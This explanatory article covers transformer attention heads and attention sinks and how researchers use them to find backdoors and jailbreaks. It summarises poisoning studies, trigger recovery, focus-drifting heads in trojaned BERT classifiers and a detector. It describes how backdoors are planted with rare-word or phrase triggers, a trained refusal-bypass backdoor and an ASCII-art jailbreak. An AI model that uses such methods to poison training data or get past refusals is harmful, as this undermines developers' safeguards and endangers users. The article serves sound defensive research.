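# Attention heads and the search for backdoors and jailbreaks in transformers

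## What is an attention head, and what do backdoors and jailbreaks do to a model?

An attention head is a unit in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Heads work in parallel, and each copies information from some positions in a text to others. Security researchers inspect individual heads to trace two kinds of failure, backdoors and jailbreaks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model's weights that appears only when the input has a particular property, called the trigger. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes an unmodified model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

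Training a large model is expensive, so many organisations download weights (the numbers that fix a network's behaviour) from a public repository and fine-tune them, which means training them further on their own task. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed that an attacker can put a backdoor into such weights and that it can survive fine-tuning. An attacker can also put poisoned text on the public web, where others may collect it as training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model trained in the study, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

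Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ask whether a defender who has only the model files can tell if the model contains a backdoor and recover its trigger. This is sometimes possible. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered a token of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. But knowing the trigger doesn't show which part of the network turns it into behaviour, and a jailbroken model has no planted trigger to recover. Anyone who wants to repair or monitor the responsible part first needs to know what the parts do.

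### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several heads, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the architecture, applies the same MLP to each position separately, so only the heads carry information from one position to another.

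Heads and MLPs add their results to the residual stream, a running vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream itself does no processing, and whatever a component adds stays unless a later component cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, the raw scores for each possible output.

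Because the embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLPs are added to the residual stream, the logits can be written as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). An analyst can use these terms to measure how much a single head directly contributed to a given output. A head's term doesn't include its indirect effects, which occur because its output also changes what later heads and MLPs read.

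### How a head works

Each head has its own query, key, value and output matrices. At every position the head multiplies the residual stream vector by the first three of these and so obtains a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions it can see:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The rows of Q and K are the queries and keys, and each has d components. The softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides them by their total, so every row of A contains attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Vaswani and colleagues included the square root because the dot product of two random vectors, with independent components of mean 0 and variance 1, has variance d. Without it, the scores for long vectors would grow so large that the softmax would pass almost no gradient back in training.

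The example below calculates the row of A for "film" in the four-token sentence "the film was dull", using a head with d = 4 and invented scores.

| Attended token | Dot product with the query of "film" | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| film | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| dull | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 |

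Most of the weight falls on one token, a pattern known as attention concentration. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight, sums the products, passes the sum through the output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "film".

Suppose that each token's vector has length 1 after the output matrix. "Dull" then contributes 0.81 and "film" 0.11. If the vector from "dull" had length 0.1 instead, its contribution would drop to 0.08, below that of "film", but the attention row would be the same. Ferrando and colleagues warn that attention weights alone do not reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. The product of weight and length is the value-weighted contribution. It can be tiny for attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a great deal of attention.

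A head therefore does two separable jobs. Queries and keys determine where it attends, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues found that this split causes errors in one-layer models without MLPs. For example, a head might attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raise the probability of "mind" and "bay" when it does. It will then promote the correct phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what it writes after attending to "keep" doesn't depend on which word it attended from.

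In a deeper model, earlier heads have already written to the residual stream, so the vector at the position of "dull" in a late layer may hold information about other words. A late head that attends to that position may be using that information rather than the word "dull" itself.

### Encoders and decoders

Transformers come in two main forms, and the difference affects where an analyst should look for the model's answer. In an encoder, every position can attend to all the others, both before and after it. The best-known encoder is BERT, whose smaller version has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads, and whose larger version has 24 layers of 16. *BERT* (2018) describes two special tokens: a classification token, CLS, which starts every input, and SEP, which separates sentences. To classify a film review, a small output layer reads the final vector at the CLS position and turns it into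 probabilities for "positive" and "negative". A word elsewhere in the review can change the classification only if attention carries its influence to the CLS position. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) repeats a common criticism that CLS is a bottleneck which discards useful information held at other tokens and in intermediate layers.

In a decoder, the form that most chatbots use, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In the example above, "film" would attend only to "the" and itself, with weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and "dull" would have a weight of zero. A trigger in the middle of a prompt therefore cannot affect the positions before it. A decoder writes text one token at a time and reads each prediction from the last position. Many decoders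 put a beginning-of-sequence token in front of the input, and every later position can attend to that token, which can attend only to itself.

### What a backdoor does

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a backdoor poisoning attack as one that makes a model behave as the attacker chooses when an input contains a particular pattern. "Trojan" means much the same. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method for a text classifier. The attacker copies some clean training examples, inserts the pattern, called the trigger, into each copy and changes its label to a chosen target class. A model trained on both the clean examples and these poisoned ones learns the ordinary task, and also learns to predict the target class when the trigger is present.

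Kurita and colleagues used meaningless rare words such as "cf" as triggers. Their model gave a sentence about a "lifeless movie about the most heinous man who ever lived" a 0.10% chance of being positive. Adding "cf" before "lifeless" raised that to 100%. A common word would be a worse trigger because it would activate the backdoor on unrelated reviews and reveal it, and because fine-tuning would probably overwrite the association.

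Two numbers describe how well such an attack works:

- Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier, one takes inputs from outside the target class, inserts the trigger and counts how many the model now assigns to the target class.
- Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. If it falls, the victim may notice that something is wrong.

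Evaluating a backdoor requires both its success rate and the model's accuracy on clean inputs. In Kurita and colleagues' sentiment experiments, a clean model had an accuracy of 92.9%, and the trigger words made it classify 4.2% of negative reviews as positive, which is the baseline for the success rate. With access to the victim's fine-tuning data, Kurita and colleagues' method reached a success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 93.1%. When the attacker had only a different set of film reviews, the method still reached 99.8% success and 92.7% clean accuracy, while a simpler method had 14.5% success and lowered clean accuracy to 83.1%.

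In one variant of their attack, they replaced the trigger word's embedding before training with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class, such as "great" and "amazing". Part of that backdoor is therefore in the embedding table, which the model uses before any attention head acts.

For models that generate text, researchers adapt the two measures to the behaviour in question. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. Attack success rate was the share of triggered generations that switched language, and clean accuracy was the share of untriggered ones that did not. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally, and found that it stayed high. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead tested fragments of the true trigger and found that a model can respond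 to much less than the full trigger the attacker chose. Their trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, five tokens in all, and in one very small model a single one of those tokens set off the backdoor about half the time.

A trigger can be a rare word, or a whole phrase or string like the DEPLOYMENT marker. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, a dissertation by Lyu (2025), also covers attacks in which the trigger is a sentence's syntax or style. In image models, the classic trigger is a small patch of pixels, which the BadNets attack introduced in 2017, and NIST describes face-recognition backdoors that respond to physical objects such as sunglasses. This variety matters for any method based on attention, because a head can attend to a rare word, but a syntactic pattern or a style is spread over the whole sentence and has no single token to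 find.

### What a jailbreak does

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a model's user writes a prompt meant to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. In one case, the user draws a forbidden term in ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot answers a request it refuses when the term is written normally.

An attacker puts a backdoor in a model's weights by tampering with the training data or the weights themselves, whereas a jailbreak exploits a model that nobody tampered with. Both can produce the same output. For example, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. This is a backdoor because the exception was added in training, though a user who saw only the output might call it a jailbreak.

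An analyst who suspects a backdoor can look for something that should not be in the network. However, NIST cites a result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the training data without some assumption about the attack. A jailbreak adds nothing to the network, so the analyst has to study how refusal normally works and how the prompt defeats it.

### From attention to cause

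Attention weights are easy to read and plot, but they are not enough to show what drives the output. Even if a head gives most of its weight to "cf" just when the review flips to positive, the arithmetic above gives reasons to doubt that "cf" drives the output through that head. The token may supply a very short vector, its position may hold information from other words, or later layers may not use what the head writes. A more direct test is to ablate the head (remove or neutralise its output) and see how the model's behaviour changes.

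Knowing which tokens an attention head attends to may not show what drives the model's output. A recent experiment on a related kind of component suggests that this problem arises in practice. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied language models in which a fixed trigger makes the model continue an English prompt in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal vectors down into simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch of language. Ablating other features, in the residual stream, did suppress the switch.

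## Why do heads attend heavily to tokens that say little?

A head cannot ignore every token, because its attention weights always add up to 1. Many heads do a narrow job, such as linking an object to its verb, and at most positions they have no relevant token to attend to. The weight then often goes to an attention sink, a token whose value vector is usually so short that the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

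An attention map can therefore show its strongest and most regular pattern where a head is doing nothing. Anyone searching the map for a trigger first needs to know which tokens receive heavy attention in an ordinary model.

### Separator tokens in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the smaller BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and recorded where its 144 heads attended. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to SEP, the separator token. SEP occurs twice in each passage, so an even spread would have given it about 1/64 of the attention.

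Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to SEP is a "no-op", an operation with no effect. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and finds the right verb 86.8% of the time. In that head, words other than nouns mostly attend to SEP. Another possible explanation is that SEP collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read. Heads should then attend widely from SEP to build the summary, but more than 90% of the attention from SEP went to the two SEP tokens themselves.

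They also calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would change the model's loss. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, changing that attention had very little effect on the loss. This fits the no-op account, but it doesn't explain how half of a head's attention can go to a token that adds so little to the head's output.

### Measuring what a head receives

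Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the answer in the vectors that the weights multiply. They wrote a head's output at position i as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

α is the attention weight from position i to position j, and f(x) is the attended token's vector after multiplication by the value and output matrices. The value-weighted contribution is therefore ‖αf(x)‖. The example below uses invented numbers for a head that attends to two tokens.

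| Attended token | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Value-weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| content word | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 |

An attention map would show a head concentrated on the separator, yet the content word contributes almost nine times as much.

In BERT, attention weight and vector length tend to offset each other. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation between them of −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for other tokens. The special tokens had very large weights, but their contributions were generally small. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, though word frequency had almost no correlation with attention weight. In a German-to-English translation system, the new measure matched source words to their translations more accurately than attention weights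 did.

The measure does not account for long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel. It also covers only what a head receives, not what later layers do with it.

Some analysts avoid the problem by leaving special tokens out of their attention maps. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns against drawing conclusions from such maps if attention to those tokens matters when the model runs. Omitting them can also create a false pattern. Suppose a head gives 0.98 of its attention to the separator and 0.02 to one other word. If the analyst drops the separator and rescales the rest, the head appears to attend only to that word.

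### The first token in language models

In decoders, the usual sink is the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to run models on texts of unlimited length. A decoder stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. When they did this with Llama-2-13B, keeping 1,024 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) was 5,158 on a long book. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

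Xiao and colleagues point out that every later position can attend to the first tokens, which makes them easy to train as sinks. Deleting them removes a large part of the softmax's denominator, so all the other weights grow. In the example above, deleting the separator would raise the content word's weight from 0.10 to 1 and its contribution from 0.40 to 4. A sink can therefore be essential even when it adds almost nothing to the head's output. This makes deleting a token from a prompt an ambiguous test, because it removes the token's content and also redistributes its attention.

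In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured how common these sinks are by counting the heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
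| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The sinks persist when the text is meaningless, but they vanish from the Llama and Mistral models when all the tokens are the same, because every position then has the same internal vector and none stands out. Training a base model to chat makes little difference. The figure for the chat version of Llama-3-8B is 98.9%. In small models that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run.

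### How a token becomes a sink

Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that sink tokens have a few enormous numbers in their residual stream vectors. For a short input, a layer of Llama-2-7B had about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four were massive. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The massive numbers appeared in the output of layer 2, always in the same two dimensions, and from layer 3 onwards attention concentrated on the tokens that had them.

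Those tokens were the first in the input and the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B, only the first token had massive activations. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occurred at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". Masking the first token in an attention map will therefore not remove every sink.

Sun and colleagues then set the massive activations in Llama-2-7B to zero, which lowered the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left it at 68.94%. The model depends on these activations, but they carry almost no information about the particular input. The vectors that heads received from the sink tokens were also nearly identical at every position and similar across inputs, so they worked like a constant added to the head's output. This limits what the value-weighted measure can show, because a constant vector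 can be fairly long without carrying information about the text.

Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B the first token's key and value were much shorter than those of other tokens, despite its large residual stream vector. The model normalises each residual stream vector before it reaches a head, which preserves the massive dimensions and shrinks the rest. The resulting key is short, but it points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so its attention score is still high.

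Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single number in the input to one feed-forward network controls whether a token develops massive activations. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes that model's sink to a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's processing of position information, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. The paper concludes that no single mechanism produces sinks in every architecture.

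In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, spare attention moved to wherever it disturbed the output least. They gave each head an extra learned key with its value vector fixed at zero, so attending to it had no effect on the output. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18.2% to zero, while 73.3% had a sink on the extra key. The model predicted text as well as before. When they instead gave the extra key a fixed value vector of large magnitude, only 1.5% of heads had a sink on it, and 25.9% had one on the first token.

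They also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately, so the weights need not add up to 1. Only 0.4% of heads then had a sink. When they kept the sigmoid but forced the weights to add up to 1, sinks returned in 30.2% of heads. In models with 1 billion parameters, removing this constraint cut the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5%, though prediction was slightly worse. These comparisons are good evidence that forcing the weights to add up to 1 is at least part of the cause of sinks.

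### Do sinks do useful work?

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks protect a model from mixing its tokens too much. After many layers of attention, or over a long text, the vectors at different positions can become so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart. Barbero and colleagues derive a limit on how far a change in one token can affect another:

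$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

The left side measures how strongly a small change in token i's initial vector alters the vector at position j after L layers. C limits how much one layer can amplify a change. Each path goes from i to j with one step per layer, and each ᾱ is the total attention along a step, plus a term for the residual stream. The first token cannot attend to later ones, so no path from a later token runs through it. Attention to the first token therefore leaves less weight for paths between other tokens, which lowers the bound on the right side. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model a change in a token also alters them.

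If the argument is right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46.0% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention, compared with 73.5% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78.3% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Small models that Barbero and colleagues trained on 128-token texts had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

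They also examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and to the beginning-of-sequence token otherwise. The apostrophe had the longest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token the shortest, so attending to this sink effectively turns the head off.

To test the mixing argument, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model's internal vectors when they had removed the beginning-of-sequence token. However, removing that token can damage a model in other ways. One model they trained had always seen the token at the start of its input, and when the token was removed, the model's sink disappeared and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may therefore come from running the model on input it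 never learned to handle.

Sinks may not always be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of vision-language models according to which the sink holds structured, global information that shapes the output. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Forgetting to Forget* that backdoor triggers worked better in sink positions than elsewhere. An analyst therefore shouldn't dismiss a token just because it is in a sink position.

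### Models designed to reduce sinks

If sinks exist because heads need a way to do nothing, designers can build one into the model. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) separates methods that give heads an explicit alternative to the sink, such as gates and learned biases, from methods that remove the cause by changing the softmax or the training process.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, calculated from the vector at the current position. A gate near 0 suppresses the head's output wherever the head attends. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. The largest activations fell from about 1,050 to 94. Gating the value vectors instead reduced the largest activations to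 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token, so massive activations are not necessary for a sink. The results also suggest that a model can get any benefits of sinks by other means.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use a learned sink term. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes how it works: each head has one extra learned score in its softmax, and the model discards the weight that this score receives. The remaining weights add up to less than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary weights by a gate:

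$$\tilde\alpha_t = \alpha_t \cdot \sigma\!\left(\log \sum_{t'} e^{s_{t'}} - b\right)$$

The s terms are the scores of the real tokens, b is the learned score and σ is the sigmoid. In "the film was dull", the exponentials of the four scores add up to 24.81. A learned score of 5 would add 148.41 to the denominator, giving a gate of 0.14. The weight on "dull" would fall from 0.81 to 0.12, but "dull" would still rank first.

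The learned term doesn't fully replace the first token as a sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found first-token sinks in GPT-OSS 20B, particularly in the middle layers. It notes that the learned term has no value vector, so it can't supply the kind of constant Sun and colleagues described. That may not be the whole explanation, because the extra key in Gu and colleagues' experiment had no value vector either, yet it fully replaced the first token as the sink. But that key's score could vary with the query, whereas GPT-OSS uses one fixed score per head. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a similar trial in which the learned term absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, while in others it still went to the first token. The developers left the term out of their final design.

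These designs change how to read an attention map. In a gated model, a head can give 0.8 of its attention to a token and still add nothing, so the value-weighted contribution has to include the gate. In a model with a learned sink term, rescaling each row of the map to sum to 1 hides when a head is mostly off.

A missing sink can also be misleading. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) explains that some layers of GPT-OSS attend only to a window of recent tokens. Once the first token leaves the window, its weight must be zero, whatever the head would otherwise have done. The paper also reports that sinks form at different depths in different models, and that Qwen3.6 repeatedly enters and leaves sink-like states across its layers. An analyst therefore needs a baseline for each model and layer.

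### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers were arguing over what attention weights can explain before most of this work on sinks. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) summarises the dispute. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights in text classifiers and found that the predictions often barely changed. They concluded that the weights did not faithfully explain why the model gave its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that such results do not fully rule out using attention weights as explanations.

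Both positions are compatible with how a head works. If several sets of attention weights lead to the same answer, the weights alone can't show why the model gave it. But the set the model used is still part of the computation, and for some heads and inputs it may be decisive. Sinks are another reason predictions can stay the same when the weights change, because moving weight between tokens that supply short vectors hardly changes a head's output.

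Dangal and Shakya tested whether the attention a token receives tracks its causal importance, using function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) in small language models. In OPT-1.3B, at 16 of the 21 distances tested, replacing prepositions reduced the probability of a later target word more than replacing the same number of content words did. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no consistent effect.

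Next, Dangal and Shakya added a fixed bonus to the attention scores of all function tokens, in every layer and head. The largest bonus raised average attention to these tokens by 16–24%. If attention tracked importance, the models should have made better use of the earlier text. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama-3.2-3B got worse, though only two runs support that result. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through the information in their internal vectors, and that the attention they receive is a poor guide to their contribution.

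Dangal and Shakya's final experiment supports this less clearly. It tested whether a model could pick out the right name among three distractors when the fact appeared up to 80 tokens earlier. They report that the rate at which attention falls with distance did not predict success. At 80 tokens, however, attention had fallen most in GPT-2, which scored 10%, less in Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 58.5%, and least in OPT-1.3B, which scored 84%. One would expect this order if attention did matter, although the models differ in many other ways. Better evidence for their view is that Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B became more accurate as the distance grew, while average attention fell. This comparison is also imperfect, because changing the distance changed the spacing between the facts.

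The bonus experiment is the stronger test because it changes attention within the same model. But Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, and some of their null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They also changed every head at once. Their findings are evidence against using average attention as a measure of importance, but one head's attention to one token could still be decisive.

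## Do triggers capture attention in backdoored text classifiers?

In most backdoored BERT classifiers, some attention heads shift their attention to the trigger when it appears in the input. Lyu and colleagues published the first study of this question in 2022 and called the effect "focus drifting". They found it far less often in clean models. But when they removed the drifting heads, most of the backdoor's effect remained.

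### Focus drifting

Lyu and colleagues studied 900 BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, half of them clean and half backdoored, and another 475 trained on the SST-2, Yelp and Amazon review collections. Each trigger was a neutral character, word (such as "entirely") or short phrase that made the model mislabel a review. On IMDB, the attack succeeded on 96.82% of poisoned reviews. The backdoored models classified 90.31% of clean reviews correctly, close to the clean models' 90.95%.

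To count drifting heads, they first needed a rule for when a head concentrates on one token. Each row of the attention matrix A has a largest weight. In a sentence of n tokens, a head is an attention focus head if the share of rows whose largest weight falls on the same token t exceeds a threshold α:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{j} A_{i,j}=t\right] > \alpha$$

The bold **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose α is 0.6 and a sentence has ten tokens. If seven of the ten rows have their largest weight on SEP, the share is 0.7 and the head passes for that sentence. A head counts as a focus head if it passes on more than β sentences from a fixed set of clean reviews.

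Lyu and colleagues sorted these heads by the token they focus on:

- Semantic heads focus on a strongly positive or negative word, such as "brilliant".
- Separator heads focus on CLS, SEP, a comma or a full stop.
- Non-semantic heads focus on any other token.

A focus head drifts if inserting the trigger moves its focus to the trigger. In one example, a head focuses on "brilliant" in a clean review, but on the trigger "entirely" once the attacker adds it in front. For each type of head, the table gives the percentage of backdoored models, then of clean models, with at least one drifting head.

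| Dataset | Semantic heads | Separator heads | Non-semantic heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 79% vs 10% | 86% vs 1% | 81% vs 18% |
| SST-2 | 74% vs 16% | 80% vs 1% | 81% vs 28% |
| Yelp | 82% vs 5% | 93% vs 1% | 89% vs 12% |
| Amazon | 81% vs 8% | 89% vs 0% | 91% vs 28% |

The rule ignores the size of the weights, so a row whose top token gets 0.15 counts as much as one whose top token gets 0.95. In backdoored IMDB models, however, the trigger received large weights, averaging 0.67 in the drifting separator heads and 0.52 in semantic heads. In clean models, the corresponding averages were 0.02 or lower.

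Separator heads distinguish backdoored from clean models best, but this may be partly due to the thresholds. A separator head had to meet its criterion in more than 36 sentences, while the other two types had to meet theirs in more than 5. Heads in a clean model can more easily reach the lower threshold by chance. Lyu and colleagues report that the difference between backdoored and clean models held over a fairly wide range of thresholds.

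The same figures show that a backdoor can work without drifting separator heads, at least as this rule counts them. On IMDB, 14% of the backdoored models had none, but the average attack success rate was almost 97%. That average could not have been above 86% if the attack had failed in all the models without such heads.

Wang (2024), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models*, reports similar results from 95 backdoored and 94 clean classifiers, but the design is so close to the 2022 paper's that they provide only weak independent confirmation. Heads that normally focus on separators or similar tokens drifted in 93.68% of the backdoored models and 2.13% of the clean ones. Semantic heads drifted in 89.89% of the backdoored models that had them, but also in 51.14% of the clean ones, so a neutral word can draw attention away from a sentiment word even without a backdoor. The effect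 was weaker in clean models, where the inserted word received an average attention weight of 0.206, compared with 0.693 in backdoored models.

Most drifting heads are in the last three layers. Lyu and colleagues describe their models as having 12 layers of 8 heads, or 96 heads in all. On average, a backdoored IMDB model had 47.34 separator heads, spread over all the layers, but only 13.91 drifted. These were in the final few layers. Semantic and non-semantic heads were mostly in the last three layers, and about 70% of each type drifted.

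Since the drifting heads are in late layers, they may turn the trigger into a wrong label, or they may attend to the trigger because earlier layers have already recognised it and changed the residual stream. A gradient-based analysis in the same paper ranked attention to the trigger as important to the prediction, but removing the heads is a more direct test.

### Removing the drifting heads

Lyu and colleagues pruned the drifting heads and measured how many more poisoned reviews the model then labelled correctly. The table shows the results for IMDB. The last column gives the gain divided by the average number of drifting heads.

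| Heads removed | Drifting heads per model | Gain in accuracy on poisoned reviews (points) | Gain per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 4.92 | 2.17 | 0.44 |
| Separator | 13.91 | 22.29 | 1.60 |
| Non-semantic | 7.04 | 6.04 | 0.86 |
| All three types | – | 30.81 | – |

Before pruning, the models labelled about 3% of poisoned reviews correctly. Pruning raised this by 30.81 points to about 34%, but a model that ignored the trigger would score about 90%. On the other three datasets, removing all the drifting heads raised accuracy by 21.67 to 32.02 points.

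Even this partial recovery is hard to interpret. With only two labels, random guessing would classify 50% of the poisoned reviews correctly, so damaging a backdoored model can raise its accuracy on them without repairing it. Lyu and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean reviews after pruning, which would help distinguish damage from repair. They also did not prune the same number of other heads as a control.

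The pruning method adds to the problem. It zeroes each pruned head's attention weights and also the value that the skip connection adds to the head's output. The skip connection carries the residual stream past the attention block, so zeroing that value deletes some of what earlier layers wrote, which may account for part of the gain.

Lyu and colleagues had expected semantic heads to matter most because the task was to judge sentiment. They suggested that separator heads had a larger effect because there were more of them. That probably explains part of the difference, but on IMDB the gain per drifting head was also nearly four times as large for separator heads as for semantic heads. Semantic heads had the smallest gain per head on all four datasets. Separator heads had the largest on three, and non-semantic heads were slightly ahead of them on Amazon.

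These averages are rough because the effect of removing one head depends on which others remain. On SST-2, the gains from removing each type of head separately add up to 16.92 points, but removing all three types together gained 23.15, possibly because the remaining heads partly compensate when only one type is removed. On Amazon, the separate gains add up to 27.37 points but the joint gain was 21.67, perhaps because some heads belong to more than one type.

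The difference between the types could have other causes. The stricter threshold for separator heads may have selected the ones that respond to the trigger most reliably. Semantic heads may also matter more than the pruning test suggests. To label a poisoned review correctly, the model still has to detect its sentiment, so removing a semantic head could weaken the trigger's effect but also remove evidence for the correct label.

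A third possibility is that the backdoor uses heads that the ordinary task doesn't need. A head that attends mostly to SEP outputs little, because separators have short value vectors. If its attention moves to a trigger with a longer value vector, its output grows, and the model can use it for the backdoor. Lyu and colleagues measured attention weights but not the length of value vectors, so their data can't confirm this.

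### A detector that searches for the trigger first

In the pruning test, Lyu and colleagues knew each model's trigger. A defender usually doesn't, so they also built a detector, AttenTD, that looks for one. It works in three steps:

1. It inserts 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into a fixed set of 80 clean sentences and keeps any word that flips the label of 90% of them.
2. It joins the five words with the strongest effect on the model's output into candidate phrases.
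3. It inserts each candidate into the clean sentences and checks whether any head drifts to it. If one does, AttenTD classifies the model as backdoored.

AttenTD's accuracy was 0.97 on IMDB, 0.95 on SST-2, 0.94 on Yelp and 0.97 on Amazon. No rival method scored above 0.73. However, three of the four rivals came from image recognition, and the fourth was designed for an older type of language model.

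Much of this success may come from the first step, since a neutral word that flips the labels of 90% of sentences is strong evidence of a backdoor even without the attention check. The check can reject a word that happens to flip labels in a clean model, but it cannot find a trigger that the search missed. It is unclear how much the check adds, because Lyu and colleagues did not test AttenTD without it or report how many clean models had words that passed the first step.

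Wang built a similar detector, which tries possible triggers and checks both label flips and attention. It never classified a clean model as backdoored, but it missed 19% of the backdoored ones. Wang traced some of these misses to phrase triggers that the single-word search did not find.

The choice of trigger words also favoured AttenTD in the 2022 tests. Lyu and colleagues drew the triggers from a lexicon of neutral words, and AttenTD searched a list of neutral words from the same kind of source, so its list probably contained many of the real triggers.

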